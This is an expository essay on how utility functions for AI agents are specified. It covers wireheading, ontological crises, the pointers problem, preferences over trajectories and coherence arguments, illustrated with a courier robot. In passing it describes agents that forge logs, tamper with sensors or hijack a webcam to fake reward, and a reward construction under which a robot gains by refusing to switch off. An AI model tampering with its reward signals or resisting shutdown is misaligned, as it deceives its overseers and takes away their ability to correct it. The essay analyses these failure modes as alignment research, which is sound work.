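Assigning utility to states of the world doesn't by itself prevent faking, because sensors are part of the world too. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models each state of the environment as including a rule that turns the true reward into the reward the agent sees. ("Wireheading" refers to rats that neglected food to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains.) Tampering with the sensor is therefore an ordinary action that leads to a state with a different rule. If an engineer assigned utility 1 to every state in which a robot's log reads "delivered", the utility function would be over the world, but the robot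 would still forge its log.

The model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair.

The proposal's biggest drawback is that the engineer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's solution is to write a specification and match it to something in the model later. For a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy, the specification might include his name, his address and photographs of him. Hibbard assumes that some algorithm can do the matching. If nothing in the model fits, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears.

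*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the mathematics of such agents more rigorous. It defines a general class of utility functions for agents that learn from histories and shows how to define the best policy for each, apparently for the first time. But somebody has to choose the utility function first, so an engineer who wants deliveries still has to decide which histories are evidence that a delivery happened.

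### When the model changes

Even a specification that matches the agent's first model may not match its next one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't fundamental and may not appear in the model. The new model is better, but the agent's goal may no longer have a definite meaning. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis* (an ontology is a model of what the world contains).

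A utility function over observations avoids the crisis, because the set of possible readings stays the same however the agent explains them. De Blanc rejects this solution for much the same reason as Hibbard. The people who build an agent want it to change the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes that the agent may try to manipulate.

He proposes instead to translate the old utility function into the new model. Each state s in the new model receives a probability of corresponding to each state o in the old one, and its utility is the average:

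U_new(s) = Σ P(o | s) × U_old(o)

To find the probabilities, de Blanc also defines a translation in the other direction. A computer then searches for the pair of translations that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions about the results of actions and what the sensors will show.

His example is an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four places, then discovers that there are five. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best of ten searches produced this translation, with the places numbered from the left:

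| Place in the new model | Corresponding place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent should therefore go to place 5, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand in place 3, the same table would give place 4 a utility of 1 and the new place 3 only about a half, which is more debatable. This is correct if the programmer meant "one step from the right-hand end" and wrong if the programmer meant "two steps from the left-hand end". The programmer never had to choose between these descriptions because both meant the same place in the four-place corridor.

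De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, and the calculation becomes impractical for large ones.

### Making as much diamond as possible

The corridor's programmer could have avoided the ambiguity by defining the goal more carefully. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) therefore chose a goal with an unusually clear physical definition. He asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it had enormous computing power. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

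The page *ontology identification* explains why AIXI can't simply adopt this goal. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict its observations. One of them may contain a perfect simulation of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. AIXI's observations do have a known format, so designers could tell it to maximise pictures of diamonds. It would then have something take over its webcam and show it such pictures.

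Suppose the designers instead limit the hypotheses to universes made of classical atoms and label every carbon atom with the number 6. They can then count the diamonds in any hypothesis. But the real universe isn't made of classical atoms, so experiments will eventually produce results that no ordinary arrangement of them can explain. The simplest hypothesis left will be that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the webcam. The agent will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. It will have no reason to care about real diamonds, because they contain none of the atoms in its definition.

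A person would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. The page calls this *utility rebinding* and offers no formula for it. Today's designers know about quantum physics and wouldn't make this particular mistake, but physical theories could change again. An AI is also likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics, which could cause the same problem.

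Redefinition can also create new questions. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it can distinguish ordinary carbon from carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but is heavier. Whether carbon-14 diamonds count depends on why somebody wanted diamonds. The page compares this with deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities of people.

One suggestion is to restrict the agent to models that represent causes, so that designers can define diamonds as the things that cause pictures of diamonds. This narrows the search, although cameras cause those pictures too. Another suggestion is to have the agent ask its programmers when it is unsure. That helps only while the agent can recognise its programmers, and a definition of "programmer" can fail in the same way as a definition of "diamond".

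### Values that refer to someone else's model

De Blanc's agent translates a goal from its own old model, whereas an AI that is supposed to help people has to translate goals from their models. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human values depend mostly on *latent variables*, which people infer rather than observe directly. For example, people care about trees, cars and the happiness of strangers they will never meet, rather than the light that reaches their eyes.

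An AI might show someone pictures from several possible worlds and ask them to rank the worlds. Some of the worlds contain a genocide, but few of the pictures show signs of it. The person ranks a world low when they notice a mass grave, usually in a picture of a news broadcast. The AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. But the person is ranking the worlds by their estimate of how good each one is, and they want the world itself to be good.

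But it is hard to say what that means, because the things people value may exist only in their models. If somebody wants ghosts to be happy, and there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to the wish. An AI that uses the person's model will make bad predictions, but the person's values may have no definite meaning in a better model. Wentworth's *pointers problem* is to determine which things in the world, if any, the variables in a person's model refer to. He offers no solution in the post.

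People may also never find out whether they got what they wanted. In a later review of the post, Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. We would care whether the names were on it, but we might never know if they were left off. A utility function over observations can't represent this preference, because our observations could be the same either way.

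Another reviewer considered the problem important but not very new, since it closely resembles de Blanc's. The reviewer suggested fixing one basic model permanently and defining the utility function in it. Every hypothesis the agent considers must then include a map from its own states to those of the basic model, but the agent can otherwise learn any physics.

For this to work, the basic model has to leave many details unspecified. If it included exact laws for classical atoms, no quantum theory would fit it. But a loose model allows several interpretations of the same theory. Two hypotheses might agree about physics, make identical predictions, and differ only in whether their maps count carbon-14 as carbon, so no observation could favour one over the other. The reviewer left open how much an agent could be guaranteed to learn in such cases.

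Wentworth called the pointers problem the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI with human values. *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and their Cruxes* still cited his post in August 2026.

### Concepts that two models must share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) gave a partial answer in *Natural Latents*, five years after Wentworth's post. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that the value of her variable follows from the values of Bob's, whatever variables he uses.

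A *natural latent* is a latent variable that meets two conditions on how it relates to separate pieces of evidence. *Mediation* means that once someone knows the variable, one piece of evidence provides no further information about another. *Redundancy* means that each piece of evidence is enough to determine the variable by itself. The temperature of a gas is an example. Widely separated parts of the gas have the same temperature, so any one of them reveals it, and once it is known, one part provides no further information about another.

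Wentworth and Lorell prove that, if both agents' variables satisfy mediation, Alice has her guarantee exactly when her variable is also redundant. If each piece of evidence determines her variable, the two pieces share that information, and Bob's variables must contain it because they account for everything the two pieces share. Conversely, Bob could use either piece of evidence as his latent variable, so Alice's variable is guaranteed to follow from his only if each piece determines it. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

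Suppose the robot's sensor and a camera at the customer's door each reliably show whether the parcel arrived. Any model that accounts for everything the two records have in common must then contain enough information to determine whether it arrived, even if nothing in the model is labelled "delivery". This guarantee fails if the robot can fake its sensor reading, because the sensor is then no longer reliable. It also doesn't cover facts that leave few traces, such as whether one person read a certain book in the year 412.

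The theorem doesn't remove the difficulty with AIXI, because a designer must be able to read the other model's latent variables to use the translation. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that some sets of observations have no natural latent.

If two agents each find a natural latent for the same observations, the two latents contain the same information. What they find therefore depends on which observations they compare. Carbon-14 behaves much like ordinary carbon in chemical tests, but weighing the atoms distinguishes them. Someone who wants diamonds has to decide whether atomic weight matters before this theorem can help.

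## Whole trajectories as the objects of preference

To rank outcomes, the shop's engineer has had to decide whether a neighbour will do instead of the customer, whether a soaked book still counts as a book, and whether to trust a sensor. The engineer can start ranking whole trajectories without answering any of these questions. For example, the engineer can place the trajectory in which the robot leaves a dry parcel half under the gate at 4:10 above or below the one in which it hands over a wet parcel at 4:12, without deciding which of them counts as a delivery.

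Byrnes calls a preference over trajectories "maximally broad" and gives a rule of conduct as an example. An agent that objects to turning left now can give −1 to every trajectory in which it turns left now and +1 to all the others, regardless of what happens afterwards.

### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2018 Shah used this breadth to show that any agent whatsoever maximises some utility function. His construction starts from the agent's policy:

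U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent's total is the sum of these numbers over all steps. An agent that follows the policy receives 1 at every step, and no other behaviour can give a higher total, so the policy is optimal.

In the two-day errand, the robot reads "full" or "empty" each day and then rings one of two bells. Suppose a wire is stuck, and the robot rings the neighbour's bell on both days whatever the sensor reads. The neighbour takes the parcel on Thursday, and on Friday the robot comes back with an empty bay and rings again. The engineer would call this a fault, but the function built from this policy gives 1 for each ring of the neighbour's bell, so the faulty robot scores the maximum of 2. The sensible plan from earlier, which tries the customer on Thursday and the neighbour on Friday if the parcel is still in the bay, scores at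 most 1.

The same method works for every other policy. A policy for this errand has ten entries, two for Thursday's possible readings and eight for the combinations of Thursday's reading, Thursday's action and Friday's reading. Each entry is one of two bells, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies that don't involve chance, and each is optimal for the function built from it. If a policy chooses at random, the engineer can give 1 to every action it sometimes takes. The policy is then optimal, though an agent that always took just one of those actions would do equally well.

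The construction doesn't use any facts about the street. The faulty robot scores 2 whether the neighbour is always in or moved away last year, and would score 2 even if it had no beliefs about neighbours. This makes the construction awkward for coherence arguments, which try to draw conclusions about an agent from the fact that it maximises expected utility.

*Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011) had already rewritten arbitrary agents as utility maximisers in much the same way. Its utility function gives 1 to an interaction history if every action in it is the one the original agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise. A critic objected that the rewritten agent works out its action by running the original agent, labels that action 1, and then picks the action with the highest label, so the last two steps are irrelevant. A defender replied that those two steps are what make the agent a utility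 maximiser. Both seem right. The function describes the behaviour correctly, but you have to know what the agent does before you can write it down, so it is no use to an engineer trying to find out what a robot should do.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses a similar function for a more practical purpose. It defines H as the set of all histories in which an AI behaves as its user intends, without disabling its off-switch, cheating when unsupervised or causing other trouble. Rewarding the AI every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H would then make good behaviour optimal. The paper offers this as a simple proof that a suitable reward function exists, provided that H isn't empty. Strictly, the AI must also be able to ensure that its history stays in H, which a courier could not do if H contained only histories in which the customer answers the door.

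The paper acknowledges that a learned model of the reward might be too small to represent the function, need too much data, or go wrong in unfamiliar situations. The proof also takes H as given, although deciding which histories belong in H is the hard part.

An even simpler function fits any behaviour by giving 0 to everything. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a classic obstacle to inferring an agent's goals from what it does. The paper adds that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can seem to have the goal of doing so, and that a rock can seem to have the goal of rolling downhill. The zero function makes all 1,024 policies optimal, so it would give a robot no reason to ring either bell, whereas the function built from the faulty robot's policy gives a reason to ring the neighbour's bell every time.

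### When the agent can stop

A co-author of the 2018 paper on reward modelling pointed out in a comment to Shah that the construction can fail if the agent can end the history early.

Suppose an errand can last up to ten steps, and the policy is to switch off at step 1. A policy must also specify actions for histories it would never produce, so suppose this one specifies that a robot still running after step 1 should ring the neighbour's bell. A robot that follows the policy switches off and earns 1. A robot that refuses to switch off earns 0 at step 1, but it can then follow the policy by ringing the bell at each of steps 2 to 10, earning 9 in total. The function was meant to make switching off optimal, but it gives the robot more reward for staying on.

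The correction gives the agent 0 at every step after it first departs from the policy. The agent then earns 0 in total if it refuses to switch off and 1 if it switches off. Shah agreed and explained that he had been assuming histories that never end, for which either version works.

The two-day errand always lasts two days, so the faulty robot's policy is optimal under both versions. Some of the other scores change.

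| Bells rung on Thursday and Friday | Original total | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|
| neighbour, neighbour | 2 | 2 |
| neighbour, customer | 1 | 1 |
| customer, neighbour | 1 | 0 |
| customer, customer | 0 | 0 |

Each row covers four of the 16 histories, because the two sensor readings don't affect the score. The correction matters only in the third row, where the robot rings the wrong bell on Thursday and the right one on Friday. Dewey's function never needed correcting, because a single wrong action makes the whole history worth 0.

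### Broad is different from vague

A vague preference over trajectories requires judgement, because a vague description has borderline cases. A broad description excludes very little. "The parcel weighs some number of grams" is broad but not vague, since it excludes nothing and no parcel is a borderline case. "The parcel is heavy" is vague, since it excludes a postcard but people could argue about a hardback.

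The function built from the faulty robot's policy is precise. It assigns a number to each of the 16 histories, and the clairvoyant from the clarity test could apply it without asking what anybody meant. It is also narrow. If every reading is possible, only 16 of the 1,024 policies are optimal for it, and those 16 produce identical behaviour. They differ only in what the robot would do on Friday if it had rung the customer's bell on Thursday, which it never does.

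The broad statement that the robot maximises some unspecified utility function over histories is compatible with all 1,024 policies. Someone who says that a robot has preferences over trajectories, and nothing more, has avoided judgement only because they have not yet described what the robot prefers.

Byrnes's function gives every trajectory either −1 or +1, so it has no borderline cases. Vagueness can return as soon as somebody tries to write a function that matches the words "turn left now". The robot might drift three degrees to the left to avoid a puddle, or turn properly but four seconds late. Some functions that fit the words give the drift −1 and others give it +1, so somebody has to choose between them, just as somebody had to decide what counts as "delivered".

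An engineer could avoid words by scoring the trajectories one at a time, but only in a toy world. The ten-day errand has 1,048,576 interaction histories. Scoring one per second, eight hours a day, would take about 36 days. A twenty-day errand would take more than 100,000 years. The co-author who corrected Shah's construction made a related point about policies, that one with no pattern is a look-up table, which for a realistic agent would be larger than the physical universe. In practice the engineer needs a rule that covers many trajectories at once, and a rule has to pick out the features that matter.

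### Decisions that remain

Even in the toy world, somebody had to make several decisions before there were any histories to rank.

The length of a step was one of them. With one action a day, no history contains two rings on the same afternoon, so no utility function over histories can reward or punish ringing twice in an afternoon. Hourly steps would allow it, but the two-day errand would then have 4⁴⁸ histories, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Very short steps cause a different problem. If the robot chooses a steering angle every hundredth of a second, a left turn is spread over several hundred actions, and no single action represents the turn.

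In choosing the robot's sensors, the engineer also decided which differences can matter, without ever writing a list of outcomes. Goals of the kind that Bowling and colleagues define can concern only the observations and actions in the histories. The bay sensor has two readings, so the robot's history is the same whether the parcel is wet or dry. Adding a moisture sensor would split "full" into "full and wet" and "full and dry", much as Maurice split staying at home in two. It would also double the number of readings and raise the number of two-day histories from 16 to 64.

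World-trajectories also require this choice. They are supposed to record everything, but in any actual model somebody decides what a world-state contains. The 9 world-trajectories of the toy errand, for example, record where the parcel is each night but not the weather.

#### Where the agent ends

An interaction history consists of what passes between the agent and its environment, so it depends on where the agent ends and the environment begins. Abel and Barreto's paper illustrates this with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of what they perceive or part of the body they perceive with. Software has the same ambiguity. If a learning program uses a neural network to process its observations, the agent might include the whole network and the program's random-number generator, or only the network's last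 few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a proof that the optimal policy can depend on which boundary is chosen.

The courier's actions depend on whether the robot's arm is part of the agent. If it is, one action is "ring the customer's bell". If the agent is only the control program, the arm belongs to the environment and the action is "send the signal to ring the customer's bell". Suppose the arm jams on Thursday and the shop has promised every customer at least one attempt. A utility function that rewards attempts gives the control program full credit because its history contains the right action, even though the history of the whole robot contains no attempt.

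Abel and colleagues go further and argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on such choices. Under the definition they adopt, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these conditions depends on a prior commitment, such as which variables to include in a causal model or which changes in behaviour count as adjustment. They call these commitments arbitrary, though their argument is philosophical and they leave the formal proof to later work. "Arbitrary" seems too strong for the courier, because an engineer who can rewrite the program but has to buy the arm from a supplier has a good reason to draw the line between them. That reason still depends on the engineer's situation, and a customer waiting for the bell to ring would probably draw the line around the whole robot.

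#### Who does the ranking

Once the histories exist, someone has to rank them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes using the public's ratings. Its agent has a model of the world that includes every person, and it asks each modelled person to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1. The agent's utility function can then be the average of these ratings.

Suppose the customer rates Friday at 0.9 because the delivery arrived, and the neighbour rates it at 0.3 because the bell interrupted a nap. The average is 0.6. If the customer's five-year-old was hoping for a toy and rates Friday at 0, the average falls to 0.4. According to the book, some people, such as young children, aren't competent to assign values to histories. Somebody must therefore decide who is competent, and including or excluding the child's rating could change which of two plans looks better.

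Nobody in this scheme has to define a delivery, because each person rates a stretch of experience as a whole and can take the nap, the book and the missing toy into account without listing them. This is an advantage of ranking trajectories, but it comes from having people judge each case, and the agent still needs a model good enough to predict their answers.

### Finding out which trajectory occurred

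An agent with a reliable memory knows its interaction history because the history consists of its own readings and actions. If the courier robot has a utility function over histories, it can calculate its score on Friday night without asking anyone. The shop can be less sure of the score, because it has only the robot's log and must trust that nobody has altered it. Even the robot can be certain only of its readings, which can be wrong, as the taped-over sensor showed.

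World-trajectories are harder to check than any outcome. Anyone who knew exactly which world-trajectory had occurred could answer any question about the result, including who had the parcel at midnight, but knowing who had it at midnight isn't enough to work out where it was on Thursday. If the shop can correctly determine where the parcel was on any given night 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will be right about both nights of the errand 90% of the time and about all ten nights of a longer errand only 60% of the time.

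Few rankings require identifying the exact trajectory. To apply Byrnes's function, an inspector needs to know only whether the robot turned left. The function divides all possible trajectories into those with a left turn and those without, and ranks all members of each group equally. These two groups are effectively outcomes. Like "delivered" and "not delivered", they need a clear boundary and some way for the inspector to tell which one occurred.

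A ranking that gave every trajectory a different score would have no groups of trajectories with the same score, and nobody could fully check it. An engineer therefore has to name outcomes once someone needs to know how well the robot did.

### Histories that break off

All 16 histories of the toy errand last two days, but a real robot's errand might end early, for example if the robot fell into a canal. If utilities belong to whole histories, someone has to decide what utility to assign to a history that is cut short.

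*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines this problem for generalised versions of AIXI. Some of the programs that serve as AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions partway through, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance and remove them. The probabilities of the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. The paper calls the shortfall *semimeasure loss*:

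L(x) = ν(x) − Σ ν(xa)

Here ν(x) is the probability the agent assigns to the history beginning with x, and the sum runs over every possible next symbol a.

Suppose that on Friday the agent gives probability 0.5 to the reading "empty", which the engineer values at 1, and 0.3 to "full", which the engineer values at 0. The loss, meaning the missing probability, is 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The engineer could handle it in several ways.

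| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| The history ends there, and the engineer values that at 0.4 | 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58 |
| The history continues in some unknown way, and the agent assumes the worst | 0.5 |
| The agent ignores it and rescales the other probabilities | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 |

The first treatment is the usual one, and researchers often describe the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. *Value Under Ignorance* proposes the second as an equally natural reading. A program that stops predicting gives no information about what comes next, so the agent should consider every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations. The paper's formula for the value, a *Choquet integral*, is then the lowest expected utility across these distributions.

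The choice can reverse what an agent does. In the paper's "perilous" environment, the agent repeatedly chooses between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward is multiplied by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8, and so on, so always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

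For action 2, the agent must also survive each step. The first reward contributes 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, and each later one contributes a quarter as much as the one before, so the total is 2/3. An agent therefore prefers action 1 if it treats the missing probability as death and values a history that ends in death by the rewards received before then.

Now suppose the agent treats the missing probability as ignorance and assumes the worst. The only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation the agent can imagine still gives a reward of 1 at every step. According to the paper, always choosing action 2 is then worth more than 2/3. The rewards the agent imagines after the history breaks off add another 2/3, for a total of 4/3, so the agent prefers action 2. If the list of possible rewards included 0, even though the environment never gave it, the worst continuation would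 give no reward. The value of action 2 would fall back to 2/3, and the agent would prefer action 1 again.

The paper gives no decisive reason to choose either reading. It finds no strong argument that the missing probability usually corresponds to a chance of death, and it acknowledges that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. The ignorance reading can make values easier for a computer to approximate, which is a practical advantage but not evidence about what the missing probability represents. The death reading has an odd consequence that earlier researchers noticed. If every reward is negative and rewards stop when a history ends, the agent will try to bring about its own death.

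#### Utility functions with no best policy

Every policy is optimal for some utility function over histories, but some utility functions over histories have no optimal policy. *Value Under Ignorance* describes an agent that is rewarded only the first time it takes a certain action. Taking it at step t earns 1 − 1/t, with no discounting for delay, so acting at step 2 earns 0.5 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step always earns more, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is optimal.

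The paper rules out such cases by requiring the utility function to be *continuous*. As a history gets longer, the utilities of all its possible continuations must converge to a single number, so that events in the very distant future make almost no difference. The waiting agent's utility function is not continuous, because after a million steps of waiting the agent could still end up with a utility of 0 or almost 1.

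Continuity guarantees a best policy, but a function can have one without being continuous. Dewey's all-or-nothing function isn't continuous on endless histories, because an agent with a perfect record can lose everything at any later step, but the function still has a best policy, the one it was built from. Requiring continuity also excludes some ordinary goals. An engineer might want to give 1 to a robot that never drops a parcel, however long it operates, and 0 to any other. To meet the requirement, the engineer would have to write a different function, perhaps one in which later drops matter less.

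### Preferences over policies

An agent's preferences could concern something broader than trajectories, such as lotteries over trajectories or policies. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective. They count one way as able to express another if, in every environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. A function that scores lotteries over trajectories can express anything that a function of trajectories can, because it can score each lottery by its expected utility. A function that scores policies can express anything that a function of lotteries can, because each policy produces one lottery in a given environment.

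The extra breadth is sometimes useful. Suppose two customers have ordered the last copy of a book, and the shop wants the robot to give each an equal chance of getting it. No utility function over who gets the book can make this the best policy. If the customers' utilities are u and v, an even chance is worth (u + v)/2, which is never more than the larger of the two, so always going to one of them would be at least as good. A function that scores lotteries can simply give its highest score to the even one. (That preference breaks the independence axiom. The shop could keep the axiom by recording a coin toss in the history and ranking histories that contain a fair toss above those that don't.)

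Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive ways of stating an objective are all impractical to optimise in general. Existing methods usually cannot optimise even arbitrary functions of trajectories.

A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that policies, rather than trajectories, are what a maximally broad preference ranks. The commenter used "policy" for the particular program or neural network that somebody might deploy, so two networks could be different policies even if they behaved identically. One could then prefer networks in which a certain connection in layer 57 is as strong as possible. The commenter offered this as an example of a nonsensical preference, and proposed a formula for picking out those that depend only on what happens after deployment:

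u(π) = v(d(π))

Here u(π) is the score of policy π, d(π) is the trajectory that results from deploying it, and v is a function that scores trajectories. A preference over policies has this form exactly when any two policies that lead to the same trajectory get the same score. The preference about layer 57 does not have this form, because two networks might make identical deliveries but differ in the strength of that connection.

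Some sensible preferences also fail, such as preferring a courier robot that would stop if somebody pressed its off-switch. If nobody presses it, the robot's trajectory could be the same as that of a robot that would have kept going, apart from the program inside it. This is partly why the commenter wanted to define a broader class of utility functions that could take into account what would have happened.

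Byrnes found the idea of preferring policies confusing, since in the usual models an agent has a policy and doesn't choose between policies. He asked about a robot that wiggles its arm in every situation. Wiggling is a consequence of its policy, so he thought the commenter would have to count it as an agent that cares about consequences. The commenter replied that the question of whether something cares about consequences applies to whatever process does the choosing. A programmer who writes the arm-wiggling code chooses it partly for its consequences and partly for other reasons, such as how easy it is to read. The finished robot doesn't search through possible actions, so the question doesn't apply to it.

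The commenter also saw a possible argument that policies aren't broader than trajectories. A complete world-trajectory includes the robot's circuits, so two robots with different programs never have the same trajectory. A function of world-trajectories could therefore score a robot by what its program would make it do if somebody pressed the off-switch. The commenter doubted that this would matter in practice, because an AI's model of the world probably won't treat the AI as just another part of the world. Interaction histories leave out the circuits, and so do most models that an engineer could write down. Under those models, two robots that differ only in how they would respond to the off-switch get the same score until somebody presses it.

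## What coherence arguments show for outcomes and for trajectories

Under Shah's construction, every policy maximises some utility function, so a faulty courier robot maximises expected utility just as a working one does. *Coherence arguments* seem to imply the opposite, since they are meant to show that an agent does worse by its own preferences if it doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility. Whether they show that a given series of choices is mistaken depends on what the agent's preferences are about.

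### A slice of pizza and a penny

Yudkowsky wrote a well-known version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). One premise is that an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function will sometimes follow a *dominated strategy*, which means that another strategy would have been better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The other is that a sufficiently capable machine won't follow strategies that people can see are dominated, because it can notice the waste if we can. Yudkowsky concludes that such a machine will look to us, at least approximately, as if it maximises expected utility.

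To support the premise about dominated strategies, he imagines a restaurant customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The waiter is about to serve a slice of mushroom, and the customer pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The waiter then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both for free, and the customer accepts each time. The customer ends up with the original slice and one penny less, and would have done better to make no trades.

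The penny stands for anything that has other uses. Yudkowsky says that even if the restaurant gains the money, the time spent moving slices around is lost to everyone. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats a version by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a person with circular preferences among San Francisco, San Jose and Oakland wastes a lot of money on taxis. Ngo's traveller likewise pays three fares of $50 and ends up back in San Francisco.

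Similar reasoning applies to quantities. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about how many lives he saves. He can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three, or $10,000 on hygiene training for nurses that saves an expected 100. If he buys only the transplant, he saves one person, whereas buying the other two would have saved an expected 103 and left him with $890,000. If each option is small compared with his budget and no rearrangement of his spending would save more people, his choices are consistent with some fixed price per life.

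For probabilities, Yudkowsky adapts Allais's pair of choices, which people use to show violations of the independence axiom.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second pair | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

Most people choose A from the first pair and B from the second. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m). No utility function can meet both conditions.

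Yudkowsky turns this inconsistency into a loss with a switch that starts at A. A coin flip will decide whether the player gets nothing (heads) or whichever option from the first pair the switch is set to (tails). Before the flip, the player therefore faces the second pair and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the player faces the first pair and pays another penny to move the switch back to A. The player has then spent two cents to get the same option they would have had by leaving the switch alone.

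### The customer who likes to see the waiter run

The pizza example assumes that the customer cares about which slice they end up eating. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes describes a different customer, who doesn't care about pizza but enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen and back. (In his retelling every swap costs a penny, but this makes no difference to his point.)

| What the customer cares about, besides money | Cost of three swaps | Gain | Is the strategy dominated? |
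|---|---|---|---|
| Which slice they eat | one penny | none | Yes, by keeping the first slice |
| Making the waiter run | one penny | three trips to the kitchen | No, if three trips are worth a penny |

The two customers hand over the same penny and eat the same mushroom slice. The second is unkind to waiters but has wasted nothing.

Ngo applies the same reasoning to his traveller in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. If the traveller has preferences over world-trajectories, paying the three fares shows only that he ranks travelling in a circle above the alternatives. Ngo infers that Yudkowsky can't have been thinking of preferences over trajectories, since he uses circular travel as an example of incoherence. People often want round trips. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) imagines an airline boasting that it has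 money-pumped a passenger who paid to fly to Paris and paid again to fly home.

The traveller's preferences could also have changed between fares. Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, and that people sometimes change theirs deliberately, under blackmail, or after a brain injury. He doesn't rely on this, because a very capable agent has good reason to protect its utility function. If it could already arrange the world perfectly by its current utility function, changing that function could never improve the result by its current standards and would often make it worse.

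The hospital example also depends on what Robert cares about. If he had promised a liver to Johnny, the boy who needs the transplant, and cared about keeping his word, buying it might not be a mistake, even though the same money could save 103 other people. Yudkowsky rules this out by stipulating that Robert cares only about the number of lives saved.

Yudkowsky considers a similar defence of people who make Allais's choices, which is that some of them may value feeling certain. He agrees that such feelings are worth something but says they don't fit into expected utility theory, where probabilities only weight the utilities. An engineer could make them fit by splitting the outcomes, as Maurice did with his holidays, so that a million dollars after a calm minute differs from a million after an anxious one. Yudkowsky also replies that a minute of calm is a poor reason to give up a good chance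 of another $4 million. This is sensible advice about what is worth wanting, but the axioms don't settle that question.

### Swapping slices through a hatch

An onlooker could try to tell the two customers apart by letting them pay to swap slices through a hatch in the kitchen wall, without involving the waiter. The customer who likes to see the waiter run will stop paying for swaps, and the customer with circular tastes will continue.

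One of Shah's critics made a general version of this point, arguing that expected utility is harder to dismiss as empty once we know what a system would do in situations that haven't arisen. Shah agreed that expected utility then has content. But he had been answering people who knew only that a future AI would be intelligent, and that alone doesn't tell them how it would behave in other situations.

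Shah's concession needs a further condition, because his construction also covers situations that never arise. We could assign the customer a utility of 1 for paying the waiter and another 1 for paying at the hatch. What happens at the hatch can refute the claim that the customer wants the waiter to run, but it can refute the claim that the customer is maximising something only if we limit what the utility may depend on.

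The critic thought that suitable limits were easy to find because resources are scarce everywhere. Even a bacterium swimming in search of food has to use its energy efficiently, so a coherence theorem should have consequences for how it swims. Shah accepted that it is often obvious what counts as a resource in a particular case, but he objected to drawing conclusions about AI without making any assumption about what counts as one. We can easily treat energy as a bacterium's resource because we already assume that the bacterium doesn't enjoy swimming.

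Another suggestion is to limit the length of the description. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising expected utility. "Best" can mean quickest. For example, most people could predict a chess program faster by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code by hand. "Best" can also mean shortest. A robot that only twitches is not goal-directed by this test, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the whole world and adds a utility function favouring twitching. The courier robot with the stuck wire fails too, because "ring the neighbour's bell" predicts everything it does.

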